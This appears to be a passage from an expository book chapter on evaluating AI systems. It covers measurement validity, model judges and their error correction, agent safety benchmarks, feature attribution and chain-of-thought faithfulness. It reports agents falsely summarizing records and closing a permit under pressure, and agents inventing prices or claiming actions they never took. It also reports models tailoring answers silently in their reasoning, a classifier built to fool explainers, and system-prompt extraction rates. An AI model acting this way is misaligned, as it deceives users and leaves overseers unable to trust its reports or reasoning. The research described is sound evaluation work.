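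Some US health care models selected patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that the patients who cost the most need the most care. Jacobs and Wallach cite an analysis of one such model in which only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy, because patients with worse access to care cost less at the same level of need.

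Social scientists test a measure for reliability and validity. Reliability is whether repeated measurements of an unchanged thing agree. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience got 6 out of 100 from a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which is hard to believe of the teacher. Validity is the degree to which a number measures the concept it is named after, and Jacobs and Wallach divide the evidence for it into seven kinds:

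- **Face validity:** the numbers look plausible.
- **Content validity:** the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else.
- **Convergent validity:** it agrees with other, already validated measures of the same concept.
- **Discriminant validity:** it doesn't track some different concept.
- **Predictive validity:** it predicts related things that were not part of the measure.
- **Hypothesis validity:** it supports what people already have good reason to believe about the concept.
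- **Consequential validity:** the effects of using it are acceptable.

Convergent validity, or agreement between measures of the same thing, can mislead. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, and the agreement would hide the flaw they share. The same problem arises when one language model checks another's verdicts.

Fairlearn's guide now has a glossary of these terms that cites Jacobs and Wallach as its source. The warning is only in the guide, and the code still accepts any column that a user calls the true label.

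### Microsoft's 2023 pipeline

For generated text, Microsoft built a system that produces both the test cases and the labels. Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*, describe it, and Wallach is one of the authors. It works as follows:

1. **Experts write templates.** For each harm, people who know the subject write an outline of a conversation with blanks in it. In one example, a user called John searches the web with a chatbot called ZBot and asks for more about a topic. A separate list fills in the topic, with entries such as the Champions League schedule or a 2007 Chevrolet pickup.
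2. **A model plays the user.** A language model receives the completed outline as its instructions and holds the conversation.
3. **The system under test replies.** The framework treats it as a black box that only has to take text and return text, so the same test can run on a chatbot, a search assistant or a summarizer.
4. **A model judges the result.** GPT-4 reads each conversation along with guidelines that the experts wrote. These define the harm, give examples and state what counts as a defect. The judge returns a score and a written reason.
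5. **Software counts the defects.** The defect rate is the share of tested outputs that the judge marks as failures.

If $s(x)$ is the judge's severity score for conversation $x$ and $t$ is the lowest score that counts as a defect, the last step is

$$\text{defect rate} = \frac{\text{number of conversations with } s(x) \ge t}{\text{number of conversations}}$$

For violent content, the experts might use a scale from 1 to 10 and set $t$ at 7. Lowering $t$ to 6 could raise the defect rate even if the system did not change, so the threshold is a policy decision as much as a technical one.

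The judge sometimes gave different answers for the same conversation, which is a reliability problem in the sense above. The team therefore ran it several times, for example five or seven, and took the most common answer. This makes the label more consistent, but the majority will still be wrong if the judge misreads the guidelines the same way each time.

Magooda and colleagues checked the judge against people on groundedness, which is whether the documents given to a system support its answer. People and GPT-4 each rated 266 answers from 1 (the documents contradict the answer) to 5 (the answer follows from them). They gave the same score 60% of the time, came within one point 80.5% of the time and came within two points 93.6% of the time. The last figure isn't evidence of skill, because a judge that gave every answer a 3 would always be within two points. The 80.5% is better evidence, but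 one point can still decide whether an answer counts as a defect. The team called the results preliminary and said it would need to know how often people agree with each other before deciding what level of agreement was acceptable.

The team then compared three unnamed models. One reproduced song lyrics in 45.8% of the relevant tests and the other two in 17.9%. The first also revealed its hidden instructions in 79.4% of attempts, against 51.5% and 53% for the others. Rates of violent content were almost the same, between 17.1% and 17.7%. The framework is best at comparisons like these because it uses the same templates and judge for every model.

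The rates are much weaker evidence about real use. Magooda and colleagues warn that a defect rate of 0% means only that the system did not appear to fail any test in the set, not that there is no risk. Real users may do things that no template covers, and the model simulating the user may not reflect how some groups of people write. The judge may also overlook a harm that it is prone to produce itself. Magooda and colleagues advise readers to treat the measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound, since missing a harm is probably worse than a false alarm. This is sensible caution, but a judge that raises false alarms can also report far more harm than there is.

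### How well judges agree with people now

The design is now common and has spread to agents. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Unlocking the Power of Agentic Applications* announced four quality measures, all judged by a GPT model. Three cover whether the agent understood the request, chose the right tools and kept to its task. The fourth, response completeness, compares the answer with a ground truth that the developer supplies, so it is the only one that still uses the equivalent of a label column.

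Several checks in 2025 and 2026 found that agent judges agreed with people about 90% of the time or more. Judges now usually give a yes-or-no verdict, which makes agreement easier than on a five-point scale, so these figures don't show how much judges have improved since 2023, when agreement was 60%.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with doctoral students who specialize in safety. In a test of whether agents game their reward, the two disagreed on at most 2 of 40 cases for each model. For tests in which agents create and reuse tools, the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

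$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge and a person each call 90% of runs safe at random, they will agree on 82% of them, and kappa will be 0. The study found a kappa of 0.72 for runs by GPT-4o and 0.82 for runs by an open model, Qwen3-235B. Both values show good agreement, though they are based on only 25 cases per model.

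People don't always agree with each other either. Magooda and colleagues point out that groups with different experiences of harm will label the same text differently, so a single figure for agreement with people depends on which people the testers asked. Where two careful people would label a trace differently, someone would have to define "unsafe" more precisely before a better judge could help.

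Among newer judges, Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's safety verdicts on 269 of 300 recorded interactions (89.7%) in *DailySafe* (2026), and matched both the safety and helpfulness verdicts on 261. The checkers inspected the disagreements case by case, which may have raised the measured agreement somewhat, because rechecking disagreements can't reveal cases where the person and the judge were both wrong. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) avoided this problem by having three experts label 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The experts had the same information as the judge, including the changes each run made to the database.

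Agreement is also the wrong measure when failures are rare. If 2% of runs fail, a judge that labels every run safe agrees with the truth 98% of the time but misses every failure.

### The arithmetic of a fallible judge

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 200 (2%) are real failures. The judge catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable runs.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
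|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Acceptable runs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All runs | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The reported failure rate is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. Of the 650 flags, 490 (about three quarters) are wrong. Yet the judge is right about 9,470 runs, and this 94.7% agreement is higher than the 89.7% in *DailySafe*.

If the developer halves the true failure rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.5% to 5.75%. With no failures, it would still be 5%. If half of the runs fail, the reported rate is 42.5%. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%, so it is a lower bound only for agents that fail often.

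A tester who knows how often the judge errs can undo the bias. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $p$ the reported rate, $q_1$ the share of real failures that the judge flags (0.80 here) and $q_0$ the share of acceptable runs that it passes (0.95). Flags come from caught failures and from false alarms:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

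In the example this is $(0.065 + 0.95 - 1)/0.75 = 0.02$, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to model judges. Agent testing took this correction from epidemiology rather than from the fairness toolkits.

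The formula has several limits, and they matter most when failures are rare. The tester doesn't know $q_0$ and $q_1$ and has to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of runs that people have also labelled. If the false-alarm rate is really 4% instead of 5%, the same 6.5% reported rate implies a true rate of 3.3%. If it is 6%, the true rate is 0.7%. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

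$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of runs that the judge scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of acceptable and failed runs in the calibration set. More judged runs shrink only the first term. With 200 acceptable and 50 failed runs in the calibration set, the standard error stays at about 2 percentage points however many runs the judge scores, which is as large as the failure rate itself.

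If people instead labelled 250 runs drawn at random and ignored the judge, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, so in this example using the judge makes the estimate worse for the same human effort. A judge helps more when it is more accurate and when failures are neither very rare nor very common. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and found that human labels alone gave lower variance than estimates that used any of the judges. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to being worth using. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was worth using.

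The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the calibration runs as on the runs under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this assumption can fail when testers calibrate a judge on one model and reuse the result for another. He measures a judge's quality as $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is no better than guessing. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a $J$ of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. In one comparison, reusing the calibration led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

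The same could happen with two booking agents that both fail 2% of the time. Suppose the second writes tidier messages, so the judge raises false alarms on only 3% of its acceptable runs. The second agent's reported failure rate is then about 4.5%, and correcting that with the first agent's calibration gives slightly less than zero, which makes the second agent look flawless. Calibrating separately for each agent avoids this but requires more labels. Fiedler also finds that PPI++, another correction, is more reliable with weak judges, but it too generally needs labels for each model.

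Even a perfect correction fixes only the total. The developer still doesn't know which 490 of the 650 flags to ignore, so someone has to read them before fixing anything. The correction also treats people's labels as the truth, and Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by some fixed procedure. If two people disagree on, say, one trace in five, the choice of procedure could move the answer by more than 2 points.

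### Saying what counts as a failure

Some of those disagreements may come from carelessness, but others are about what the word means. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a way to separate the two. They adapt a four-level framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition that specifies which observable things count and how they combine. The instrument is whatever applies the definition, such as a classifier, guidelines for human raters or a prompt for a model judge. The measurement is the resulting number or label.

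Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every kind of insult. To systematize it, a team might choose certain groups and certain linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The instrument could be a set of trained raters with written guidelines, and the measurement would be the number of such patterns in each output.

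Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. A rater asked to find "stereotypes" without a definition has to supply one. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, shorter version of the argument, gives the example of hate speech. The term can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies a vulnerable group's basic standing. Two raters using different definitions could each apply theirs perfectly and still disagree.

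"The agent exceeded its authority" needs the same treatment. For the agent that books a Berlin trip, with invented results, the levels could look like this:

| Level | "The agent exceeded its authority" |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Anything people might mean, from overspending to reading private mail |
| Systematized concept | Without asking first, the agent spent over the user's limit, or changed a record or sent a message that the request did not cover |
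| Instrument | A program that checks payments and calendar changes, and a model judge that reads the agent's emails |
| Measurement | 12 of 400 runs, or 3% |

Most of the argument should be about the second row. This definition leaves out reading. If the agent opened mail unrelated to the trip in 40 other runs, a definition that included reading would give 13% instead of 3% from the same traces. Someone also has to decide whether a forbidden payment counts if the bank blocks it, and whether "book me a hotel" permits a non-refundable one. A user or a privacy lawyer can contribute to these decisions without reading any code.

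Existing instruments settle these questions in different places. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) prompts its judge to decide whether the agent served the request and stayed "within permitted scope", and separately whether the agent did anything unsafe, even at the user's request. That separation is useful systematization, since a user can authorize something dangerous. But the judge still has to infer the permitted scope from the request and the trace.

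*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests the safety of agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios, each of which sets a boundary on what the agent may do. In one, an agent helps process building permits. It may inspect records and prepare recommendations, but must not finalize a permit while a fire-safety reinspection is pending. A simulated user presses it to hurry. The agent looks up the records, which show the pending reinspection, then writes a summary saying that it found no blocking discrepancy and closes the permit.

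They score such runs in two ways. They count the runs in which the agent calls a tool on a list of unsafe tools, and they have GPT-5.4 judge the whole trace. Closing the permit adds a run to the count. If the agent had stopped after the false summary, the count would probably have missed the problem, but a judge could have caught it. The attack success rate, their term for the share of runs judged unsafe, averaged 47.1% across 12 agents.

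GPT-5.4 also helped write the scenarios, built the simulated tools and generated the user's pressure, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the test and the marking. Jia and colleagues added three other model judges as a check, but agreement among models may have the same weakness as agreement among arrest-based risk tools. They also had people check the judge's verdicts independently, which is a better test because people are less likely to share a model's particular mistakes.

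Wallach and colleagues test instruments using the seven kinds of validity from an earlier paper by Jacobs and Wallach. They cite that paper, and Jacobs is also a coauthor of theirs. This is one of the clearest documented cases of a method passing from fairness research to the testing of generative systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same scheme to model judges.

For the booking agent, a tester could compare the judge's verdicts with the payment log (convergent validity), check that the score doesn't just rise with the length of the run (discriminant validity), and see whether it predicts which users dispute a charge (predictive validity). The tester could also consider the effects of using the score (consequential validity). A developer who trains the agent to lower it may get an agent that asks for permission at every step, until users approve everything without reading.

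One objection is that this process is too elaborate for a test. Wallach and colleagues answer that anyone who already thinks about their assumptions will find it easy to write them down. That is a fair answer for contested ideas like authority or harm, but the process would be excessive for the €300 limit, since nobody disputes what €300 means. Wallach and colleagues also admit that there is no definite answer to how much validity is enough, except that higher stakes call for more evidence. So the framework can be used to explain why two tests disagree, but not to decide which definition to adopt.

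Definitions may also need to change after release. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, compare this with car safety, where European regulators widened "crashworthiness" to include pedestrians and cyclists. In their example, a model writes code that works in tests, but users often misunderstand and misapply the code. A developer who learns this from monitoring could add a test of the code's readability. They cite the 2023 Microsoft framework as one of the newer, more interactive kinds of testing, but say that large gaps remain.

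### Checking the end state instead

A tester can avoid much of the trouble with judges by checking the state the agent leaves behind. If the task was to cancel an order, a program can check the database to see whether the order is cancelled. If the task was to fix a bug, the program can run the software's tests. The expected end state, which someone writes down beforehand, replaces the recorded label. The check gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. It also accepts different routes to the same result, which suits agents.

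*HAS-Bench* (2026) uses model judges only for what code can't compute from the environment, such as whether the agent asked a good clarifying question. Ordinary code checks the final state and counts breaches involving protected actions. For the judged part, two people independently label each sampled item, and a third settles disagreements.

But an agent can reach the right end state and still behave badly along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers under a written policy. They counted a success as corrupt if the agent reached the expected result but broke the policy, misstated it, invented data, claimed actions it had not taken, ignored the user's wishes or left a question unanswered. Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the agent and the domain.

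On the airline tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 60% to 44% when corrupt successes no longer counted, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 40% to 9%. On the retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking under the original count (68% against 61%) but lower under the stricter one (16% against 27%). Mistral often made up prices, flight details and confirmation numbers. GPT-5 sometimes told a customer that it would do something and then never made the tool call.

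These percentages depend on how strict the definition is. A single misstatement of the policy disqualifies a run just as an unauthorized refund does, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that weighting violations by severity would be a natural next step. The percentages also depend on a model judge, GPT-5, which was one of the three agents tested. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them for each agent. Some of the false alarms were over minor differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". So false alarms explain little of the gap, at least for airlines. But the researchers read only runs that the judge had flagged, so they could not tell how many violations it missed.

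The expected end state can be wrong. Some τ-bench tasks left out legitimate ways to help the customer. In some, a database check penalized an alternative that a written criterion in the same benchmark accepted. In others, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action, and the benchmark accidentally scored the run as a success. This is the same kind of fault as using an arrest to stand in for a crime, but it is easier to fix because the benchmark's author can rewrite the task.

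Code can check some of an agent's actions as well as the final result. When the judge flagged a call as unnecessary or forbidden, Cao and colleagues compared the agent's actions with the list that the task required. This confirmed 60 of 67 flags for unnecessary calls and 155 of 171 for forbidden ones. This check works only if someone can list the required actions in advance. In computer-use tasks, where an agent clicks and types in ordinary software, a task can take hundreds of steps and have many valid routes. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) therefore uses a model judge to determine which subgoal each step serves and whether the step makes progress, and scores the judge against people's labels for the same steps.

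For the Berlin trip, a program can compare the fare with €300 and the flight times with the calendar. It can also list every file the agent opened, which would show if the agent opened the passport scan needlessly. The final booking wouldn't show that. If the confirmation email describes a non-refundable room as "flexible", the database will still look right. To catch that error, a judge has to compare the email with the hotel's terms, and people have to read enough such emails to know how often the judge is wrong.

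## Feature attribution: explaining a number, a text or a whole run

A developer who finds a misleading email from the booking agent will want to know what led to it, such as a line on the hotel's page or a phrase in the user's request. For tabular models, the toolkits addressed this kind of question with feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods, both vary the input and measure how one number changes. A loan model already outputs such a number, the probability of default, but for an email somebody has to choose a number to represent it, and the explanation depends on that choice.

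### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to explain single predictions by any classifier. To explain why a classifier put a text in some category, it works as follows:

1. It makes many altered copies of the text by deleting random words.
2. It gets the classifier's probability for each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
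4. It fits a linear model that predicts the probability from which words are present, using only a handful of words.

The weights in the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimizes

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the original input $x$, $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity.

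Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that one prediction depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words come from message headers, and the classifier's reliance on them could not be detected from its accuracy alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

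"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes two cases where LIME fails. If the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, no linear model will match it. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", LIME can't explain this by blanking out patches, because the tone isn't in any one patch.

### SHAP: dividing the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked how an explanation should divide credit between features. They set three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Only one set of scores meets all three, the Shapley values from game theory:

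$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a loan model has only two features, with these invented predictions for one applicant:

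| Known about the applicant | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% |
| Low income | 12% |
| Several recent loans | 14% |
| Both | 30% |

If income comes first, it adds 4 points and the loans then add 18. If the loans come first, they add 6 and income then adds 16. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orderings, which gives income 10 points and the loans 12. These add up to 22 points, the difference between 8% and 30%.

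Of those 22 points, 12 arise only from the combination, and SHAP splits those 12 equally between the two features. That is a reasonable way to divide credit, but the 12 points that SHAP gives loans in total don't predict how far the applicant's risk would fall if they paid the loans off.

The exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of features. The Fairlearn lending study has 121 features, which gives more than $10^{36}$ subsets, so software uses a sample of them. It usually fills in the features outside each subset as if they were independent of those in it, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

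### What went wrong with the explanations

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists could use such explanations to find faults. Two of the team, Nori and Jenkins, had also built InterpretML, Microsoft's explanation toolkit. The team planted common problems in a US census table. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, which made predicted income spike at that age. They then gave eleven data scientists a model trained on the table, with charts from either SHAP or InterpretML's directly readable models.

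Only four of the eleven participants recognized the spike as a problem. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were about as willing as the others to deploy it, and few voiced suspicion. People read InterpretML's charts more accurately than SHAP's, so design helps. But the main problem was that people took a plausible chart as evidence that the model was sound, and a better formula wouldn't have fixed that.

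The formulas had a weakness of their own. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that labelled defendants in the COMPAS data as high or low risk purely by race. They wrapped it in a second program:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real person} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The racist classifier $f$ classifies real defendants, and a harmless one, $\psi$, which uses an irrelevant made-up feature, classifies everything else. LIME and SHAP learn mostly from altered rows, which an ordinary classifier can distinguish from real ones. The irrelevant feature displaced race as the top explanation for every defendant in the test set with LIME, and for 84% of them with SHAP.

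This trick requires a dishonest developer, so it is little threat to someone debugging an in-house model. It matters more to a regulator who can only query the model. Explanations of honestly built models can also be unreliable, because both methods still rely on inputs that the model would never receive in use. A hotel page with random words removed is also an unusual input.

### ICX360 puts the number back

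IBM released ICX360, short for In-Context Explainability 360, in November 2025. It explains a language model's output by scoring parts of the prompt, including any documents in it. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns the generated text into a number. Versions of LIME and SHAP can then run much as they did on tabular models.

The part of ICX360 that does this comes from Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. If the developer can see the model's probabilities, the scalarizer measures how likely the original output would have been under an altered prompt:

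$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the altered prompt, $y_1$ to $y_\ell$ are the pieces of the original output, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before piece $t$. If the output is a single piece, the formula gives the log probability of a class, which LIME and SHAP could already explain. If the model returns only text, the scalarizer instead generates a new output from the altered prompt and measures how similar it is to the original.

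Scoring every word in a long prompt would take too many queries, so the software scores whole sentences and then divides only the important ones into phrases or words. In one example, a model summarized a news story about a skull found beside a road. The software traced "further skeletal remains" in the summary to the same words in the story, and "motorway" to the road's name, M54.

ICX360's two other methods are CELL and Token Highlighter. CELL searches for a small edit to the prompt that changes the answer in some chosen respect. If a user asks for the best "price" instead of the best "way" to get from New York to Los Angeles, the answer changes from "Airline" to "$1,099". Token Highlighter, which needs access to the model's internals, can score how strongly each part of a prompt pushes the model towards agreeing to a request. In a prompt about a warrior training recruits, the sentence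 asking how to cause physical harm scored 0.19, and the two sentences that set the scene scored 0.15 and 0.14. Token Highlighter is the ICX360 method closest to agent safety, because a tester could use it in the same way to look for instructions hidden in a web page.

The inheritance here is well documented. IBM's AI Explainability 360, which Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) describe in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, has one base class for explainers that can only query a model and another for those that can look inside it. They are called `LocalBBExplainer` and `LocalWBExplainer`. ICX360 has base classes with the same names, and Wei and colleagues cite the older toolkit for them. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes such classes as a place for developers to add new methods. Three people, Wei, Luss and Chen, are authors of both the 2019 and the 2025 papers. (IBM's other "360"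 products are a matter for the later discussion of companies.)

The structure carried over better than the range of uses. Arya and colleagues considered three audiences for explanations of a loan model. A loan officer might want to see similar applicants, a rejected applicant might want to know what to change, and a bank executive might want to know how the model behaves overall. ICX360 explains one output at a time, so it is of little use to the executive.

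### The choice of score

An ICX360 user, unlike a loan officer, has to decide what the model's output means before asking for an explanation. Suppose a model reads a hotel page and writes, "You can cancel this room free of charge until Friday." Without the page's sentence on cancellation, it writes, "You cannot cancel this room free of charge." Without a sentence about the river view, it writes, "Yes, cancelling costs nothing before the weekend." A score that counts shared words would rate the river-view sentence as more important, because removing it changed more of the wording, while a score for contradiction would rate the cancellation sentence as more important.

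Averaging over the whole output can also hide a large change in the one word that matters. If an altered prompt makes the word "flexible" about 150 times less likely in a 100-token email, and the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the average log probability falls by only 0.05.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that different scores ranked the parts of the same input differently. On news summaries, the rankings from two of the similarity scores had a correlation of 0.75, and the rankings from log probability differed clearly from those of all the similarity scores. They tested the rankings by removing the highest-ranked parts of the input and measuring how much the output changed. This test also requires a score, and explanations generally did best when it used the score that had produced them. Explanations from log probability did well under all three test scores, so they recommend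 log probability where available.

People disagreed with the automated test. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more thought that BERTScore, a similarity score, explained the summary faithfully than thought log probability did. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the survey measures how faithful an explanation seems. Given Kaur's study, that is a good reason to give the automated test more weight.

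### SHAP on a whole run

A run has an obvious number to explain, 1 for success and 0 for failure, but it has no fixed row of features. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) built such a row and applied SHAP to it.

The study began with ordinary classifiers that separate IT job postings from others, and checked whether attribution still ranked the words in the same order after small changes to the input. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network, so stability fell even without an agent involved. A stable ranking can also be wrong, since a fooled explainer could rank the same irrelevant feature first every time.

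They then ran one agent on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench and another on 33 web tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked six kinds of fault. One was losing track of the state, for example by working from a booking that had since changed. In the airline runs, this fault appeared in 53% of failures and 19% of successes, which makes it 2.7 times as common in failures. The published rates imply these counts:

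| Airline runs | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-tracking fault | 6 | 10 | 37.5% |
| No such fault | 25 | 9 | 73.5% |
| All | 31 | 19 | 62% |

The success rate was 36 percentage points lower in runs with the fault, or 49% in relative terms. But the rates for all six kinds of fault fit 31 successes and 19 failures, while elsewhere the paper reports 28 and 22. If three of the 31 successes were really failures, the success rate would still be lower in runs with the fault, but by anywhere from 27 to 55 points, depending on which three.

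Given the counts in the table, a result this extreme would occur about 3% of the time if the fault and the outcome were unrelated. This is only moderate evidence, because the researchers looked at six kinds of fault and highlighted the one with the largest gap.

According to the abstract, the fault "reduces success probability by 49%", which treats an association as a cause. This is risky because runs with incorrect tool calls succeeded more often than runs without them (70% against 57%), though the errors themselves are unlikely to have helped. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that such errors are minor and may come with more complex use of tools. Similarly, a customer who keeps changing a booking could make the state harder to track and the task harder in other ways. A test for cause would be to correct the agent's picture of the booking partway through and see whether more runs succeed.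 The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions are mainly correlational.

The web results are much weaker. Only 2 of 33 runs (6%) succeeded, although the paper lists the accuracy as 17.39%. The agent chose a wrong tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and the paper concludes that such choices are "hard blockers". But even if tool choice were unrelated to success, there would be a 29% chance that both successes fell among the 18 runs without a wrong choice.

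For the last step, Chaduvula and colleagues turned each airline run into a row recording whether each of six faults occurred, trained a logistic regression to predict success from it, and applied SHAP to the regression. They then averaged the absolute value of each fault's SHAP score over the runs. Departing from the user's intent had the highest average at 0.47, followed by faulty state tracking at 0.42 and incorrect tool calls at 0.415.

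*Summarize with Caution* (2022), from Microsoft, had already called this kind of average "makeshift". Here it puts state tracking and incorrect tool calls almost level, although one goes with failure and the other with success. It also depends on how common a fault is. For a linear model, if a share $p$ of runs has a fault with coefficient $w$, the average works out as

$$2p(1-p)\,|w|$$

The judge marked a departure from intent in 25 runs and a state-tracking fault in 16. If the researchers averaged over all 50 runs, the two coefficients were nearly equal (about 0.95 and 0.97), and departure from intent ranked first only because it was more common.

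SHAP explained the regression here and only indirectly explained the agent. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can't reliably find where an agent's run went wrong. That is true of this setup, but the result was almost inevitable because a row of six faults doesn't record when they occurred. They didn't test attribution on single steps, such as scoring which earlier messages led the agent to call the payment form. They say this could be informative if the explanation also covers the agent's state and the tools it could have chosen.

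### The model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an agent's trace often includes this reasoning. It is more model output that needs explaining, even though it looks like an explanation that needs no scalarizer. It differs from attribution, which measures what happens when the input changes.

Language models can explain other models fairly well. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (*In-Context Explainers*, 2023) showed GPT-4 sixteen altered rows with a tabular classifier's predictions and asked it to rank the features by importance. Its rankings were about as faithful as those of established methods such as LIME and SHAP. When the classifier was a logistic regression, the researchers could check the ranking against its coefficients. A language model's explanation of its own behavior can't be checked this way, so testers introduce a known cause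 of that behavior and see whether the model mentions it.

In the usual test, the tester adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the measure as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{answers that switched to the hint and credited it}}{\text{answers that switched to the hint}}$$

According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned using such hints less than 20% of the time. The paper adds that these models are still more faithful than those not trained to reason. The test may somewhat understate faithfulness, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. Other studies suggest that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer.

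A perfect score wouldn't be conclusive. *A Removal Based Approach* proves that its method scores exactly 1, but the proof assumes a helper model that always recognizes whether an explanation credits the hint. The score also covers only the hint the tester planted. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work showing that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because their reasoning leaves out key factors.

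Agents get much of their information from tools, and Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, found that this makes unfaithful reasoning worse. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's view. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. Among answers that matched the user's view, they counted how often the reasoning stated the decision to tailor the answer.

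All 15 models stated the decision less often when the text came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the user's view from raw emails or browsing history than when they read a summary. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap between user and tool text by at most 7 points.

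What matters to a monitor is how often the model tailors its answer silently. Gema and colleagues calculate this as

$$\text{silent tailoring} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

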